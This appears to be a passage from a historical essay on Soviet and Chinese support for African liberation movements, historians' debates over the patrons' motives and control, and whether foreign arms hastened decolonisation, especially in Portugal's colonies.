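|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | ZAPU | ZANU |
| South Africa | ANC | Pan Africanist Congress |
| Angola | MPLA | First the MPLA, later UNITA and the FNLA |
| Mozambique | FRELIMO | FRELIMO |
| Guinea-Bissau | PAIGC | PAIGC |

China trained some of the first ANC fighters in 1961 and 1962, before its quarrel with Moscow became public. The ANC later sided with the Soviet Union, and China turned to the Pan Africanist Congress, which had broken away from the ANC in 1959 because it objected to working with white communists.

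The division in Zimbabwe also began within the movement, not with foreign patrons. ZANU's founders left ZAPU in August 1963, chiefly because they had lost confidence in its leader, Joshua Nkomo. ZAPU already had ties to Moscow, which treated the new party as a group of splitters, so ZANU asked China for training and got it. From then on, each party could get weapons and fight without joining the other or accepting its leader. African governments repeatedly urged them to unite, but a Moscow-backed conference in Khartoum in 1969 made this harder by naming six "authentic" movements, including ZAPU but not ZANU.

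The armies of ZANU and ZAPU combined in late 1975, under pressure from the African presidents who hosted them. Within months, their fighters clashed in shared camps in Tanzania, where dozens died, and the joint army broke up. But the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union also had a military advantage. Without Chinese support, ZANU might have had no serious army, and Rhodesia would not have had to fight ZANU's guerrillas from Mozambique as well as ZAPU's from Zambia.

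Mozambique had fewer such problems because neighbouring Tanzania allowed only FRELIMO to fight from its territory. Splinter groups left FRELIMO too, and China gave some help to one of them, but even a group with foreign support had no good way into the country. In Angola, rival movements had bases in different neighbouring states, so nobody could impose a single movement in this way, and in 1975 China and the Soviet Union were arming opposite sides.

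### The second Bandung

In 1955, leaders of 29 Asian and African governments met in Bandung, Indonesia, without the Soviet Union. China wanted a second conference and hoped to keep the Soviet Union out again, arguing that it was a European power. Moscow replied that most of its territory lay in Asia. Governments that took aid from both did not want to vote on the question, and preparations for a meeting in Algiers in June 1965 dragged on without settling it.

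Ten days before the conference was to open, Algerian officers overthrew Ben Bella. Press' *Algeria Still Wants Summit* (1965) reports that 45 Chinese delegates were on their way from Cairo when their ambassador told them to turn back. The organisers postponed the meeting until November, but by then it looked as if many governments would admit the Soviet Union. China, which had campaigned for the conference for years, asked for another delay, and the conference never took place.

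The same quarrel disrupted the Afro-Asian Peoples' Solidarity Organisation, which brought together parties and movements rather than governments. African delegates came to its meetings to ask for help against Portugal and South Africa, but had to listen to Soviet and Chinese speakers attack each other. The organisation had planned to hold its 1967 conference in Beijing, but its council voted to move it. China then stopped taking part, and the next full conference did not open until 1972.

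## Why did the patrons help, and how much control did it buy?

Moscow and Beijing each accused the other of helping liberation movements only when it suited their own diplomacy. Historians have four main explanations for Soviet help: rivalry with the United States, rivalry with China, belief in the cause, and the initiative of middle-ranking officials. Any of these could explain the same arms shipment, so the useful evidence comes from cases where they would have led to different decisions.

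### Rivals in Washington and Beijing

The historian Sergey Radchenko argues in *To Run the World* that Soviet leaders most wanted the United States to recognise their country as an equal. *Book Review Roundtable*, by Pomar, Stoner and colleagues, reports that he found hardly any Marxism-Leninism in the memoranda behind Soviet decisions and treats ideology as "window dressing" for foreign communists. But officials who take a doctrine for granted have little reason to restate it to each other. Kathryn Stoner, one of the reviewers, objects that Radchenko concentrates on leaders' personalities and neglects ideology, economics and domestic politics.

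*Libertação e Guerra Fria* (Telepneva 2025), the Portuguese edition of *Cold War Liberation*, finds that détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers in the early 1970s, had very little effect on Soviet policy in Africa. Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964, wanted arms agreements and summits with Washington. If the desire for American recognition had governed his African policy, he should have cut back support for wars against Portugal, a NATO member. Instead, Moscow sent the PAIGC far more equipment after assassins killed its leader, Amílcar Cabral, in January 1973.

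Rivalry with the United States may still have been a motive. Competing in Guinea-Bissau was unlikely to derail a summit, so it carried little diplomatic risk for Moscow. The head of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, took a strategic interest in poorer countries, and according to the CIA, the GRU had listening posts in Angola and Mozambique after independence. But Moscow had begun helping movements in the Portuguese colonies in 1961, when it could not count on getting such posts.

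Rivalry with China best explains Soviet support for FRELIMO in Mozambique. Soviet officials thought many of its leaders were "anti-Soviet" and too fond of Chinese ideas, yet they kept negotiating with the movement and eventually sent it advanced weapons. Telepneva attributes this support partly to Moscow's wish to limit Chinese influence. The GRU and the army also valued Mozambique for its border with South Africa.

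Rivalry with China cannot explain the largest Soviet commitments, however. Between 1976 and 1988, Moscow sent Angola weapons for Cuban as well as Angolan troops, worth 3.4 billion roubles. By then China was doing much less in Africa, and the main threats to the Angolan government were South Africa and UNITA.

### How far can a former Soviet official be trusted?

Vladimir Shubin makes the best-known case that the Soviets helped out of belief. In *The Hot “Cold War”*, he writes that Soviet officials and soldiers in southern Africa, many of whom he knew personally, saw themselves as helping a just struggle against imperialism and racism rather than fighting a proxy war with Washington. According to Visser (2018), Shubin was an officer in the Soviet armed forces, then secretary of the Solidarity Committee and eventually head of the party's African Section. He wrote the book to "set the record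 straight".

Shubin was defending his own life's work and that of his colleagues, and the South African government gave him a high honour for it in 2006. He is more reliable on meetings and deliveries than on motives, since even an honest official may remember only the most flattering reason for a decision. Historians still need his account, however. Telepneva cites his book for two points about Soviet dealings with the MPLA in 1975 for which she could not find records in the Russian archives. She also thanks him for contacts and advice, so her interviews are not a fully independent check on his account.

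Vasilii Solodovnikov, a former Soviet ambassador to Zambia, told Telepneva in 2015, at the age of 97, that helping the movements had been "our sacred duty". But Andrei Urnov, who had worked in the party's African Section, said that ideology went together with geopolitics and that the Soviet Union, as a great power, wanted to expand its "sphere of influence". Urnov's remark deserves more weight because it does not flatter his old department. Personal gain also played a part. Moscow usually paid its military advisers abroad in foreign currency, and they earned much more than the average Soviet wage.

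The best evidence that some officials meant what they said comes from the end of the Cold War. In 1989 and 1990 Solodovnikov wrote to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to warn against building relations with South Africa's white government at the ANC's expense. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was then seeking better relations with the West and did not want this advice. Solodovnikov and several colleagues kept arguing for the old alliances after those alliances had stopped being useful to the leadership.

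### The men in the middle

In Telepneva's own explanation, Africa was never a priority for Soviet leaders, who left it largely to International Department officials, diplomats and intelligence officers. These people got to know the movements' leaders and decided what their superiors read about them. Petr Evsiukov, the desk officer for the Portuguese colonies, could therefore influence decisions well above his rank.

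The three movements that fought Portugal won Soviet support for different reasons. A general theory of Soviet foreign policy would not predict this, because the movements had the same enemy and appealed to the same patron in the same years. Amílcar Cabral of the PAIGC won the trust of Soviet and Czechoslovak officials through personal diplomacy, while FRELIMO benefited from Moscow's fear of China. The MPLA's leader, Agostinho Neto, got on badly with Soviet officials, who criticised his strategy and listened to his opponents, but he kept their support because of his Marxist credentials, his ties to the Portuguese Communist Party and his ability to survive as leader.

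Telepneva's evidence may exaggerate the officials' importance. She was often the first researcher to see the International Department's files on Africa, but the operational files of the KGB and the GRU remain closed. A historian who reads mainly what middle-ranking officials wrote will see them as central to events. The officials also needed approval for important decisions. When South African communists asked Moscow about starting an armed struggle in November 1961, even Boris Ponomarev, the head of the International Department, had to refer the question to the top leadership.

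The amounts of aid suggest a limit to the officials' influence. The PAIGC received about 25.5 million roubles in Soviet military aid between 1961 and 1974, plus between $35,000 and $100,000 in cash in the years for which figures survive. In an average year after 1975, Angola received roughly ten times as much as the PAIGC did in its entire war. An official at desk-officer level could not commit sums as large as Angola's, though he could help prepare the decision.

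Brezhnev's poor health made this easier. Small Wars Journal's *Intermediaries of Liberation* (2026) quotes Radchenko, a historian who otherwise concentrates on the top leaders, as saying that with the leadership in decline, ideas from lower levels "suddenly turned into policy" through bureaucratic inertia. Party officials in foreign affairs had been influential largely because their leaders were not paying attention. Once Gorbachev took a personal interest in changing policy, the officials who disagreed could not stop him, and around 1988 about a hundred of the "old" officials lost their posts.

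### Was the patron itself an empire?

The Soviet Union ruled many peoples who had never chosen to join it. The tsars had conquered Central Asia in the nineteenth century, and the Bolsheviks kept it by force. In the early 1930s the forced collectivisation of farms and herds caused a famine in Kazakhstan that killed about 1.5 million people, most of them Kazakhs. Stalin annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, after a secret agreement with Hitler, and later deported tens of thousands of their people. In November 1956, as the Soviet government condemned the attack on Egypt, its troops killed some 2,500 Hungarians while putting down their revolt. China's army entered Tibet in 1950 and crushed an uprising there in 1959.

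When Khrushchev demanded an immediate end to colonialism at the United Nations in 1960, delegates raised the Soviet Union's own record. The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, asked how many human beings the Soviet Union had liberated, and called for free elections for the Ukrainians and the Baltic peoples. On 12 October Lorenzo Sumulong of the Philippines, an American colony until 1946, said that the debate should also cover the peoples of Eastern Europe whom Moscow had deprived of their rights. Khrushchev called him a lackey of American imperialism. In the uproar Khrushchev pounded his desk with his fists and, by many accounts, with a shoe.

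He had already given a more considered answer in his main speech to the Assembly, which presented the Central Asian republics as former tsarist colonies that had gained industry, schools and equality under Soviet rule. Gerasimov adds that party officials wanted Soviet experts on Asia and Africa to appear abroad as a multiethnic community that had itself escaped colonial rule. Some of those involved, including Nuritdin Mukhitdinov, an Uzbek in the Soviet leadership, and Gafurov, the Tajik director of the Institute of Oriental Studies, sincerely sympathised with the liberation movements.

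The Soviet government did build factories and schools in the region, where few people had been able to read before 1917. But the republics could not choose their own leaders, and nobody could safely campaign for secession, even though the Soviet constitution gave the republics the right to secede. European governments also defended their rule by pointing to the schools and hospitals they had built, and Khrushchev had not accepted that defence.

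The United Nations soon adopted a rule that favoured Moscow. On 15 December 1960, a day after its declaration against colonialism, the General Assembly decided that a territory was presumed to be a colony if it was geographically separate and ethnically or culturally distinct from the country that ruled it. Critics called this the "salt water" test because in practice it covered overseas possessions and left out conquests across a land border. Many new states did not want a broader rule because they had restless minorities.

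The People's Republic of China did not yet have a seat at the United Nations, but the General Assembly discussed Tibet in 1959 at the request of Ireland and Malaya, both former British possessions. The Assembly voted 45 to 9 to call for respect for the Tibetans' rights, with Britain and France abstaining. China and the Soviet Union also accused each other of colonialism. In 1960 Beijing demanded that Moscow close its Institute of Chinese Studies, which Beijing called a neocolonialist undertaking.

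The charge of empire was largely true, but Soviet or Chinese help could still be useful. Algerian fighters could use Czechoslovak rifles regardless of the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising, and a state can help end a rival's empire while keeping its own. Many governments in Asia and Africa reasoned this way. India, for example, voted in November 1956 against a resolution that called for free elections in Hungary under United Nations supervision.

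A patron's behaviour at home and on its borders mattered more to nearby clients. Angola was thousands of kilometres from the nearest Soviet army base. The Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979, and China attacked Vietnam, its former client, in the same year.

### Who used whom?

In *Cold War and Decolonization in Lusophone Africa*, Machava takes Telepneva's main point to be that the revolutionaries were agents of their own emancipation and "not puppets". Colonial governments often claimed almost the reverse, that liberation movements were Moscow's agents. Cabral is Telepneva's best example. Cuban advisers repeatedly challenged his cautious military strategy, and Soviet and Czechoslovak advisers joined the argument, but he kept to it without losing his Soviet weapons.

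Moscow could not reliably direct its clients after independence either. In 1984 Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, agreed with South Africa to restrict the ANC, another Soviet client, in return for an end to South African support for the rebels he was fighting. Much earlier, Touré had expelled the Soviet ambassador from Guinea despite receiving a Soviet loan. The historian Vladislav Zubok thinks Soviet leaders became "prisoners" of agile allies such as Neto and Cuba's Fidel Castro, who drew them into Africa.

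Telepneva wrote mainly about leaders who got help. Their rivals, whom Moscow refused, had fewer options, and ordinary fighters had no say in where their weapons came from. Moscow also had some power over all three movements because only the Soviet Union could supply the heavier weapons they wanted later in their wars.

The Algerians tried to influence how long a patron would support them. In a March 1961 note, Algeria's provisional government (GPRA) warned that China might drop Algeria once China was no longer isolated. This was awkward for the Algerians because Moscow was campaigning to get Beijing into the United Nations, and if it succeeded, Algeria might lose China's support.

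The GPRA hoped that posting a representative to Beijing would create "an irreversible situation". To abandon the Algerians, China would then have had to break off formal relations, presumably in view of other African governments it was courting, instead of letting informal contacts lapse. This might have made desertion embarrassing, but an Algerian diplomat could not have forced China to send weapons. The war ended before the plan was tested.

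### The ANC and the communists

The argument about control is fiercest over South Africa, because the ANC worked closely with the South African Communist Party (SACP), which was loyal to Moscow. In *External Mission*, the historian Stephen Ellis argued that the communists pushed the ANC into armed struggle in 1961 and later gained strategic control of its organisation in exile. If he was right, Moscow could use the SACP to influence the ANC without giving it orders.

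Hugh Macmillan, a historian of the ANC's exile in Zambia, accused Ellis of a "conspiracy theory of history" and of choosing evidence to fit it. Ellis replied that every historian selects evidence, and that he had dismissed talk of communist influence as propaganda until interviews with rank-and-file exiles gradually changed his mind. *Debate* (Cambridge University Press, 2015) reprints part of their exchange.

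Macmillan and Ellis also disagreed about whether Nelson Mandela, the first commander of the ANC's armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe, had belonged to the South African Communist Party (SACP). Mandela always denied it, but after he died in 2013, the SACP announced that he had been a member and had sat on its central committee. Macmillan saw no reason to doubt Mandela's word, while Ellis pointed out that Mandela had attended top party meetings from 1960 to 1962. Membership would not prove that he took instructions. Somerville (2015) reports the historian Saul Dubow's remark that the exact relationship matters less than the policies that came from it.

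The start of the armed struggle suggests that the initiative came from South Africa. Filatova writes in *Comrade Mandela's legacy to the ANC* that the communist party's leadership made the decision. This supports Ellis's view that the party was important, but the South Africans brought the question to Moscow, where Ponomarev had no answer ready. Even if the communists did steer the ANC, they were not necessarily under Soviet direction.

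Irina Filatova, who wrote *The Hidden Thread* with Apollon Davidson, looks for Soviet influence in ideas instead. In *The ANC and the Soviets*, she argues that Moscow had "no need to dictate" from the 1960s to the 1980s because the leaders of all three organisations already thought alike. She traces one theory, the "national democratic revolution", from one organisation to the next. This theory was behind the "national democracies" that the meeting of 81 communist parties had endorsed in 1960. South African delegates helped edit that meeting's documents, and the SACP copied whole passages into its 1962 programme. The ANC adopted very similar language at a conference in Morogoro, Tanzania, in 1969.

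The ANC also badly needed Soviet help. Moscow began funding the ANC in 1960, when no other government would. In 1969, after Tanzania ordered the ANC to leave its military camp, the Soviet Union flew the fighters out and housed and trained them for three years. Filatova doubts that Umkhonto would have achieved much without such support. Yet the SACP never had to account for the money it received, according to Shubin, whereas Western donors usually specified what their grants were for. Moscow probably did not want close control, since requiring accounts would have been a simple way to exercise it.

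Somerville, who reported on southern Africa for decades, thinks that Filatova and Davidson exaggerate the Soviet role. In his view, the ANC sought Soviet and communist allies because of apartheid and South Africa's economy, and it steered them rather than the other way round. He points out that the ANC kept some Marxist vocabulary but did not govern as a socialist party.

The ANC's record in power partly supports him. It accepted a market economy and a constitution with independent courts, although Soviet writing on the national democratic revolution had no place for checks on the government. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, three years before the ANC took office, so this record cannot show what the ANC would have done if its patron had survived. Filatova thinks Soviet habits may have encouraged the party's later centralism and intolerance of opposition, but admits that nobody can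 prove it. Zimbabwe's rulers developed the same habits even though Moscow had backed their rivals.

### Russia's use of this history

Russian leaders now claim the Soviet record as their own. TASS reported that President Vladimir Putin, in a greeting to a forum called "For the freedom of nations", said Russia had done much to crush the colonial system. In Ghana News Agency's *Russia stands for ‘Freedom of Nations’* (2025), he calls neocolonialism a "shameful legacy" of centuries of plunder.

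Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet, says that the United Nations adopted its 1960 declaration against colonialism "at the USSR's initiative". Khrushchev did bring the subject to the General Assembly, but the Assembly adopted a different text from the Soviet draft. Sputnik also lists Libya among the countries the Soviet Union supported, but that passage doesn't mention that Stalin had asked to govern part of it.

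In July 2025 several former liberation movements that now govern their countries met in South Africa. RT, another state outlet, named the ANC, FRELIMO, SWAPO and ZANU-PF among them. ZANU-PF's predecessor, ZANU, had been a client of China rather than Moscow. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, sent a message supporting the fight against neocolonialism, according to QOSHE's *Russia backs Africa’s anti-neocolonial and push for multipolarity*.

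Russia was also only one of fifteen Soviet republics. PostPravda.info's *Russia’s Information War in Africa* notes that Soviet Ukraine sat on the UN's committee against apartheid, and accuses Russia of claiming this shared past for itself while trying to reconquer Ukraine, a former possession. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia uses deception to recruit African students to fight in Ukraine* (2026) says that Moscow wants African support for its anti-Western views and access to resources without triggering sanctions. Estonia is not a neutral observer, given its history with Moscow, but some historians describe Russia's interests in similar terms.

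Telepneva considers Russia's motives in Africa today very different from Soviet ones. In *South Africa and Russia*, Zelenova and Naidu describe a relationship that began in solidarity with the ANC and has become increasingly pragmatic. In his Small Wars Journal review, the historian and US Army officer Sam Wilkins argues that Russian operatives have "traded ideology for access" to minerals and bases, but that people on the ground still draw Moscow into local conflicts as they did in the 1970s. His comparison fits only part of the Soviet past. Russia's security contractors mostly protect African governments already in power, much as Soviet advisers did in Angola after 1975, whereas Cabral was trying to overthrow a government.

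## Did outside support bring independence sooner?

Putin's claim that Russia did much to crush the colonial system can be right only if, without Soviet help, some colonies would have become independent later or not at all. Historians cannot test this directly, but they can compare revolts that had foreign weapons with revolts that did not, and they can read what Western officials wrote about whether to stay in the colonies or leave.

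### A ruler's calculation

In this hypothetical example, a colony is worth £100 million a year to the country that rules it, counting trade, prestige and the political weight of its settlers. Soldiers and administrators cost £60 million a year. The ruler gains £40 million by staying another year, so it stays.

Outside support directly raises the ruler's cost of staying. If a patron now sends the rebels mortars and mines, the ruler needs more troops, its costs rise to £110 million, and it loses £10 million a year by staying.

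The indirect effect can bring independence sooner even without arms deliveries. Suppose a friendly government after independence would be worth £500 million to the old ruler in future trade and bases, and one allied with its rival would be worth nothing. If each year of delay adds ten percentage points to the chance that the nationalists turn to the rival, a year's delay costs the ruler a tenth of £500 million, or £50 million. That is more than the £40 million it gains by staying, so it leaves.

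As a rule, the colonial ruler stays another year if V − C > r × F. V is the colony's yearly value, and C is the yearly cost of holding it. F is the value of a friendly successor, and r is how much a year's delay raises the risk of losing that successor to the rival. Foreign weapons raise C, and fear of the rival raises the ruler's estimate of r.

But r can also be negative. If the strongest nationalists are already communists, the ruler may expect a few more years of police work to produce a friendlier successor, so fear of the rival becomes a reason to stay. An ally that shares this fear may even pay part of the cost of staying.

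| Situation (£ million a year) | Value of colony | Cost of holding it | Cost of delay | Gain from staying | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patron | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Stay |
| Patron sends arms | 100 | 110 | 0 | −10 | Leave |
| No arms, but delay helps the rival | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 | Leave |
| Patron sends arms, ally pays 30 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | Stay |
| No arms, and delay weakens the rival's friends | 100 | 60 | −50 | 90 | Stay |

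### Revolts with and without foreign weapons

Most colonies became independent without the use of foreign weapons. None of the sixteen African states that joined the United Nations in 1960 had won independence with Soviet arms. In the Gold Coast, later Ghana, Britain held elections and gave Africans most of the ministries in 1951, when Stalin was still alive and Moscow had almost no contacts in the colony.

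That leaves only a few wars to compare:

| Territory | War began | Communist arms before independence | Rebels' position at the end | Independence | Who took power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | 1947 | None | Defeated by the end of 1948 | 1960 | Moderates close to France |
| Kenya | 1952 | None | Defeated by the end of 1956 | 1963 | A nationalist party led by Jomo Kenyatta |
| Cameroon (French part) | 1956 | Very few | Still fighting | 1960 | The rebels' opponents |
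| Algeria | 1954 | Many | Weak inside the country, intact across the borders | 1962 | The rebels |
| Guinea-Bissau | 1963 | Many | Gaining ground | 1974 | The rebels |
| Mozambique | 1964 | Many | Advancing slowly | 1975 | The rebels |
| Angola | 1961 | Many | Close to a standstill | 1975 | The MPLA, during a civil war |

Going by the dates alone, foreign weapons did not hasten independence. The three territories without significant communist arms became independent four to thirteen years after their wars began, and the four with them after eight to fourteen years. But the rulers who faced well-armed rebels were also the ones most determined to stay, so V in the example was unusually high for them. France had about a million European settlers in Algeria, and Portugal refused to give up any colony.

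In Madagascar, rebels attacked French posts in March 1947, mostly with spears and knives. France brought in troops from its other colonies and put down the revolt within two years. Estimates of Malagasy deaths run from 11,000 to almost 90,000. France also dissolved the main nationalist party and imprisoned its members of parliament. The rebels were on an island, the French navy controlled the sea, and no outside power was looking for movements to support that year. Madagascar became independent in 1960 along with most of French Africa, including colonies that had never rebelled.

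Kenya's rebels, whom the British called Mau Mau, were mainly Kikuyu, a people who had lost land to white settlers. They fought from the forests with captured and homemade guns, far from any friendly border. Britain had defeated them by the end of 1956, after hanging more than a thousand people and detaining tens of thousands, at a cost of about £55 million. In 1959 guards at the Hola detention camp beat eleven prisoners to death, which caused a scandal in London, and early the next year the British government accepted that Africans would rule Kenya. The revolt had no foreign backer and was defeated, but the expense and scandal of suppressing it still made Britain unwilling to keep defending settler rule.

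Cameroon is the closest example of outside support indirectly bringing independence sooner. The rebels belonged to the Union of the Peoples of Cameroon, a left-wing party that France banned in 1955. French troops killed its leader, Ruben Um Nyobè, in 1958. China, Egypt and Guinea helped the party's exiles, but little of this help reached the fighters before independence. In January 1960 France handed power to Ahmadou Ahidjo, an opponent of the rebels, who kept fighting them with French support until 1971. Independence under Ahidjo deprived the rebels of their best argument. But France had already promised to lead Cameroon, a United Nations trust territory, to self-government, so the revolt was not its only reason to hurry.

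Algeria is a weaker case for the direct effect than the volume of weapons suggests. By 1960 French offensives had broken up most of the guerrilla units that the border fences had cut off from foreign supplies. But the FLN's army in Tunisia and Morocco survived, so France could not end the war despite winning its battles. France had given up those two protectorates in 1956, partly to concentrate its forces on Algeria. The Algerian war therefore probably hastened independence in both countries, an effect that comparing one revolt with another would miss.

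Foreign weapons had a clearer effect on who took power than on when they took it. In Algeria, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, the colonial power handed control to the movement that had fought it, because that movement still had an army. In Madagascar and Cameroon, power went to people who had opposed the rebels or stayed out of the fighting. Kenya is a less clear case, since Britain had jailed Kenyatta in 1953 for managing Mau Mau, but the evidence against him was poor and he gave the forest fighters little share in his government.

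### Three wars against Portugal

Portugal's colonies offer a better comparison, because the same government was fighting all three wars in the same years. Soviet weapons made the biggest difference in Guinea-Bissau. According to Telepneva, General António de Spínola found the Portuguese campaign near collapse when he took command there in 1968. He raised his force to 40,000 men, built schools and hospitals, and held the PAIGC to a stalemate.

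Portugal's main advantage was in the air. In November 1972 Moscow approved Cabral's request for shoulder-fired Strela-2 missiles. On 28 March 1973 a PAIGC team shot down a jet, and the Portuguese stopped flying. In May the PAIGC captured Guileje, an important post near the border with Guinea. The air force later resumed flying with new tactics, but isolated garrisons could no longer rely on it.

The government also changed its position on negotiating. Marcelo Caetano, who had succeeded the dictator António de Oliveira Salazar in 1968, had earlier forbidden Spínola to negotiate with Cabral. In March 1974, a year after the first missile strike, Caetano's envoys met the PAIGC in London. The envoys refused to discuss independence for Cape Verde, but the two sides agreed to meet again in May. This change is the best evidence that Soviet weapons directly influenced a colonial government.

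FRELIMO achieved less in Mozambique. A large Portuguese offensive in 1970 drove it from its northern bases, but the movement opened a new front in the west and later attacked the railway to the port of Beira. Telepneva describes its progress by 1974 as modest. It also had Strela missiles but did not use them until April that year.

In Angola the Portuguese were winning. They sprayed defoliants on crops in rebel areas, and by the end of 1972 colonial officials believed they had cut the insurgents' strength by more than half in two years. The MPLA then split. Soviet commanders blamed its leader, Neto, and Moscow suspended its aid to him in January 1974. Angola nevertheless became independent in November 1975, after the government in Lisbon changed.

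### Why the officers rebelled

The Armed Forces Movement, a secret group of mostly junior officers, overthrew Caetano on 25 April 1974, in less than a day. The regime's security service was unprepared. Its deputy head was abroad and heard the news from the director of French foreign intelligence.

That detail comes from one of the books discussed in *The bloodless end of the Salazar regime, fifty years on* (2024), a review of four new studies. All four treat the long African wars as the chief cause of the coup, although inflation was high and the oil crisis of 1973 had hit Portugal hard. According to *Portuguese revolution of 1974–1975* (2023), an encyclopedia article, the officers acted because they thought the wars were unwinnable and because they resented a rule that let noncareer officers overtake them in promotion. Skorzynski writes that the officers began to organise in September 1973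 over how the government treated them, and only later aimed to end the wars.

But the war had also caused the promotion dispute. After twelve years of fighting, the military academy could not attract enough cadets, so the government offered conscript officers a short route into the regular army. The career officers who objected were mostly captains and majors, who served repeated tours in Africa.

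Senior officers worried instead that they would be blamed for defeat, as Salazar had blamed the army when India seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961. According to Telepneva, that memory haunted Spínola when he returned from Guinea-Bissau in 1973. He wrote *Portugal and the Future*, which proposed a negotiated end to the wars. Caetano responded by demanding that the generals publicly swear loyalty to his African policy, and Spínola refused.

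Soviet support may explain only part of this. Soviet missiles made Guinea-Bissau the war that Portuguese officers most expected to lose, and several conspirators had served there, including Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who planned the coup. Yet Portugal kept its largest force in Angola, where the rebels were weakest. It needed soldiers there simply because there was a war, and a movement with old rifles might have tied down almost as many.

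Still, three movements could hardly have fought for ten years or more without foreign weapons and bases. Outside support was therefore probably necessary for the coup to happen as early as 1974. Without the wars, the Portuguese dictatorship might have survived a few years longer, but a later government probably would not have kept colonies that the rest of Europe had long since given up.

The coup did not bring independence by itself. Spínola became president and wanted a referendum on the colonies' future ties with Portugal. In talks that began in May, his negotiators could offer the PAIGC only a ceasefire. The PAIGC refused and meanwhile took effective control of Guinea-Bissau's towns. The talks broke down on 14 June, but within months Lisbon agreed to hand over both Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. A movement without an army would have found it much harder to reject the referendum.

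Telepneva finds that Moscow was urging the movements at this point to put less pressure on Lisbon, because the leader of the Portuguese communists had just joined the new government and Moscow did not want to endanger him. This contradicts Spínola's claim to President Richard Nixon that the Soviets had wrecked the talks because they wanted bases in Cape Verde. Had the movements followed Moscow's advice, independence might have come later.

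### Fear of Moscow in Western records

On 3 February 1960 Harold Macmillan told South Africa's parliament in Cape Town that a "wind of change" was blowing through the continent. In the passage printed in South African History Online's *Wind Change Speech*, he then said the great issue of the late twentieth century was whether "the uncommitted peoples of Asia and Africa" would swing to the East or to the West. He hoped self-government within the Commonwealth would be successful enough to win them for the West.

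Macmillan's 1960 ‘Wind of Change’ speech is better evidence of what he thought would persuade his hosts than of why Britain was leaving. Although it sounds as if he is explaining that Britain must leave before its subjects turn to Moscow, he was speaking to white South African politicians who hated communism, and the Soviet threat was the argument most likely to impress them. Dubow (2011), in *Macmillan, Verwoerd, and the 1960 ‘Wind of Change’ Speech*, reads the speech as far more conciliatory than its reputation suggests.

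In July 1959 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, sent the cabinet a secret study of Africa's next ten years, available in Politicsweb's *How the British govt viewed the future of Africa in 1959*. The study described an indirect effect of Soviet support, warning that Moscow was presenting itself to Africans as "an alternative political sponsor" and another source of economic help. It considered this especially dangerous for Britain because most of the conflict between white settlers and Africans was in Commonwealth territories.

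But the same officials traced the demand for independence to a general African wish to be rid of European rule, not to Moscow, and noted that no British territory in Africa had an organised communist party. They hoped that Pan-Africanism, the movement for African unity, might become a natural defence against Soviet influence. If so, handing power to African nationalists could protect Western interests. The study was also meant to prepare Britain for discussions with its allies, above all the United States, so the officials had a reason to stress the Soviet danger.

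Britain had other reasons to leave. It was ending conscription, so it would soon have fewer soldiers for colonial wars, and the Hola deaths had embarrassed the government. Fear of Moscow probably strengthened a case that ministers already found convincing, and nothing in the study shows that they would have stayed without that fear.

American officials wanted independence to come neither too late nor too soon. In August 1958 the National Security Council, which advised President Eisenhower, warned that communists might benefit if colonial rulers frustrated African nationalism. The council also wrote that "premature independence" would harm American interests as much as continued old-fashioned colonialism. It wanted to support noncommunist nationalists, but only after weighing the effect on relations with NATO allies. It admitted that communism had not yet been a major problem south of the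 Sahara.

This was an old position. In 1951 the State Department thought the colonial powers needed reassurance that Washington was not trying to bring about early independence. Another policy paper from the early 1950s, published by the State Department, advised against both pressing for premature self-government and supporting "inexcusable procrastination" by the colonial powers. Since American officials gave this advice for years while the pace of decolonisation changed sharply, their advice cannot explain why so many colonies became independent in 1960.

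Fear of communist intervention had a similarly mixed effect in Algeria. As Connelly recounts in *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization*, the GPRA formally asked China for "volunteers" in the autumn of 1960. Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether their arrival would mean war. The council agreed that if communist regular troops entered Algeria, the North Atlantic Treaty would oblige the United States to help France. The request gave Washington a strong reason to want the war to end quickly, but the arrival of Chinese soldiers might have led American soldiers to join the French side.

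Fear of communism sometimes clearly delayed independence, because the ruler stayed on in the hope that delay would produce a friendlier successor. In the South American colony of British Guiana, voters elected a government under the Marxist Cheddi Jagan in 1953. Britain suspended the constitution after 133 days and sent troops. When Jagan won again in 1961, President Kennedy's government pressed London not to grant independence while Jagan was in power. Britain changed the voting system, Jagan lost office in 1964, and the colony became independent as Guyana in 1966.

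### How Portugal used the Cold War

Portugal was a founding member of NATO and owned the Azores, Atlantic islands with an air base that the American military considered vital. Telepneva explains that Salazar skilfully used access to the base to resist Western pressure to decolonise.

In 1961, after the Angolan revolt began, the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations and restricted Portugal's use of American weapons in Africa. When the agreement on the Azores base expired at the end of 1962, Salazar did not sign a new one but allowed the Americans to stay from year to year. Washington then risked losing the base whenever it criticised him, and soon criticised him less.

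Nwaubani (2003) cites Thomas Noer's conclusion that the United States followed a "Europe first approach" to Africa from 1948 to 1968, and David Gibbs's objection that American anticolonialism deserves more credit. American Foreign Relations' *Self Determination U.S. policy in Africa* mostly supports Noer's view. Washington's priority was opposing communism, so it left African affairs largely to its European allies and broadly supported them, "even Portugal".

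West Germany had sold Portugal the jet that the PAIGC shot down in March 1973, a model built for NATO. Détente also helped Portugal. The historian Rui Lopes, whom Telepneva cites, argues that it made Western cooperation with disreputable governments seem more acceptable. Portugal had secret military agreements with Rhodesia and South Africa, and let Rhodesian troops pursue guerrillas into Mozambique.

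The Cold War armed Portugal's enemies, but it also helped Portugal keep its empire by giving it allies that needed its goodwill. These two effects did not necessarily cancel out. Soviet aid to the movements grew in the early 1970s, while some of Portugal's Western support was weakening. Sweden began sending the PAIGC food and medicine after Cabral visited Stockholm in 1968. Pope Paul VI received the leaders of all three movements in 1970, which embarrassed a Catholic dictatorship that called them terrorists. In July 1973 *The Times* of London reported that Portuguese troops had massacred hundreds of villagers at Wiriyamu in Mozambique. These events did not depend on communist support, and they also made the wars harder to continue.

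### What the statistics can show

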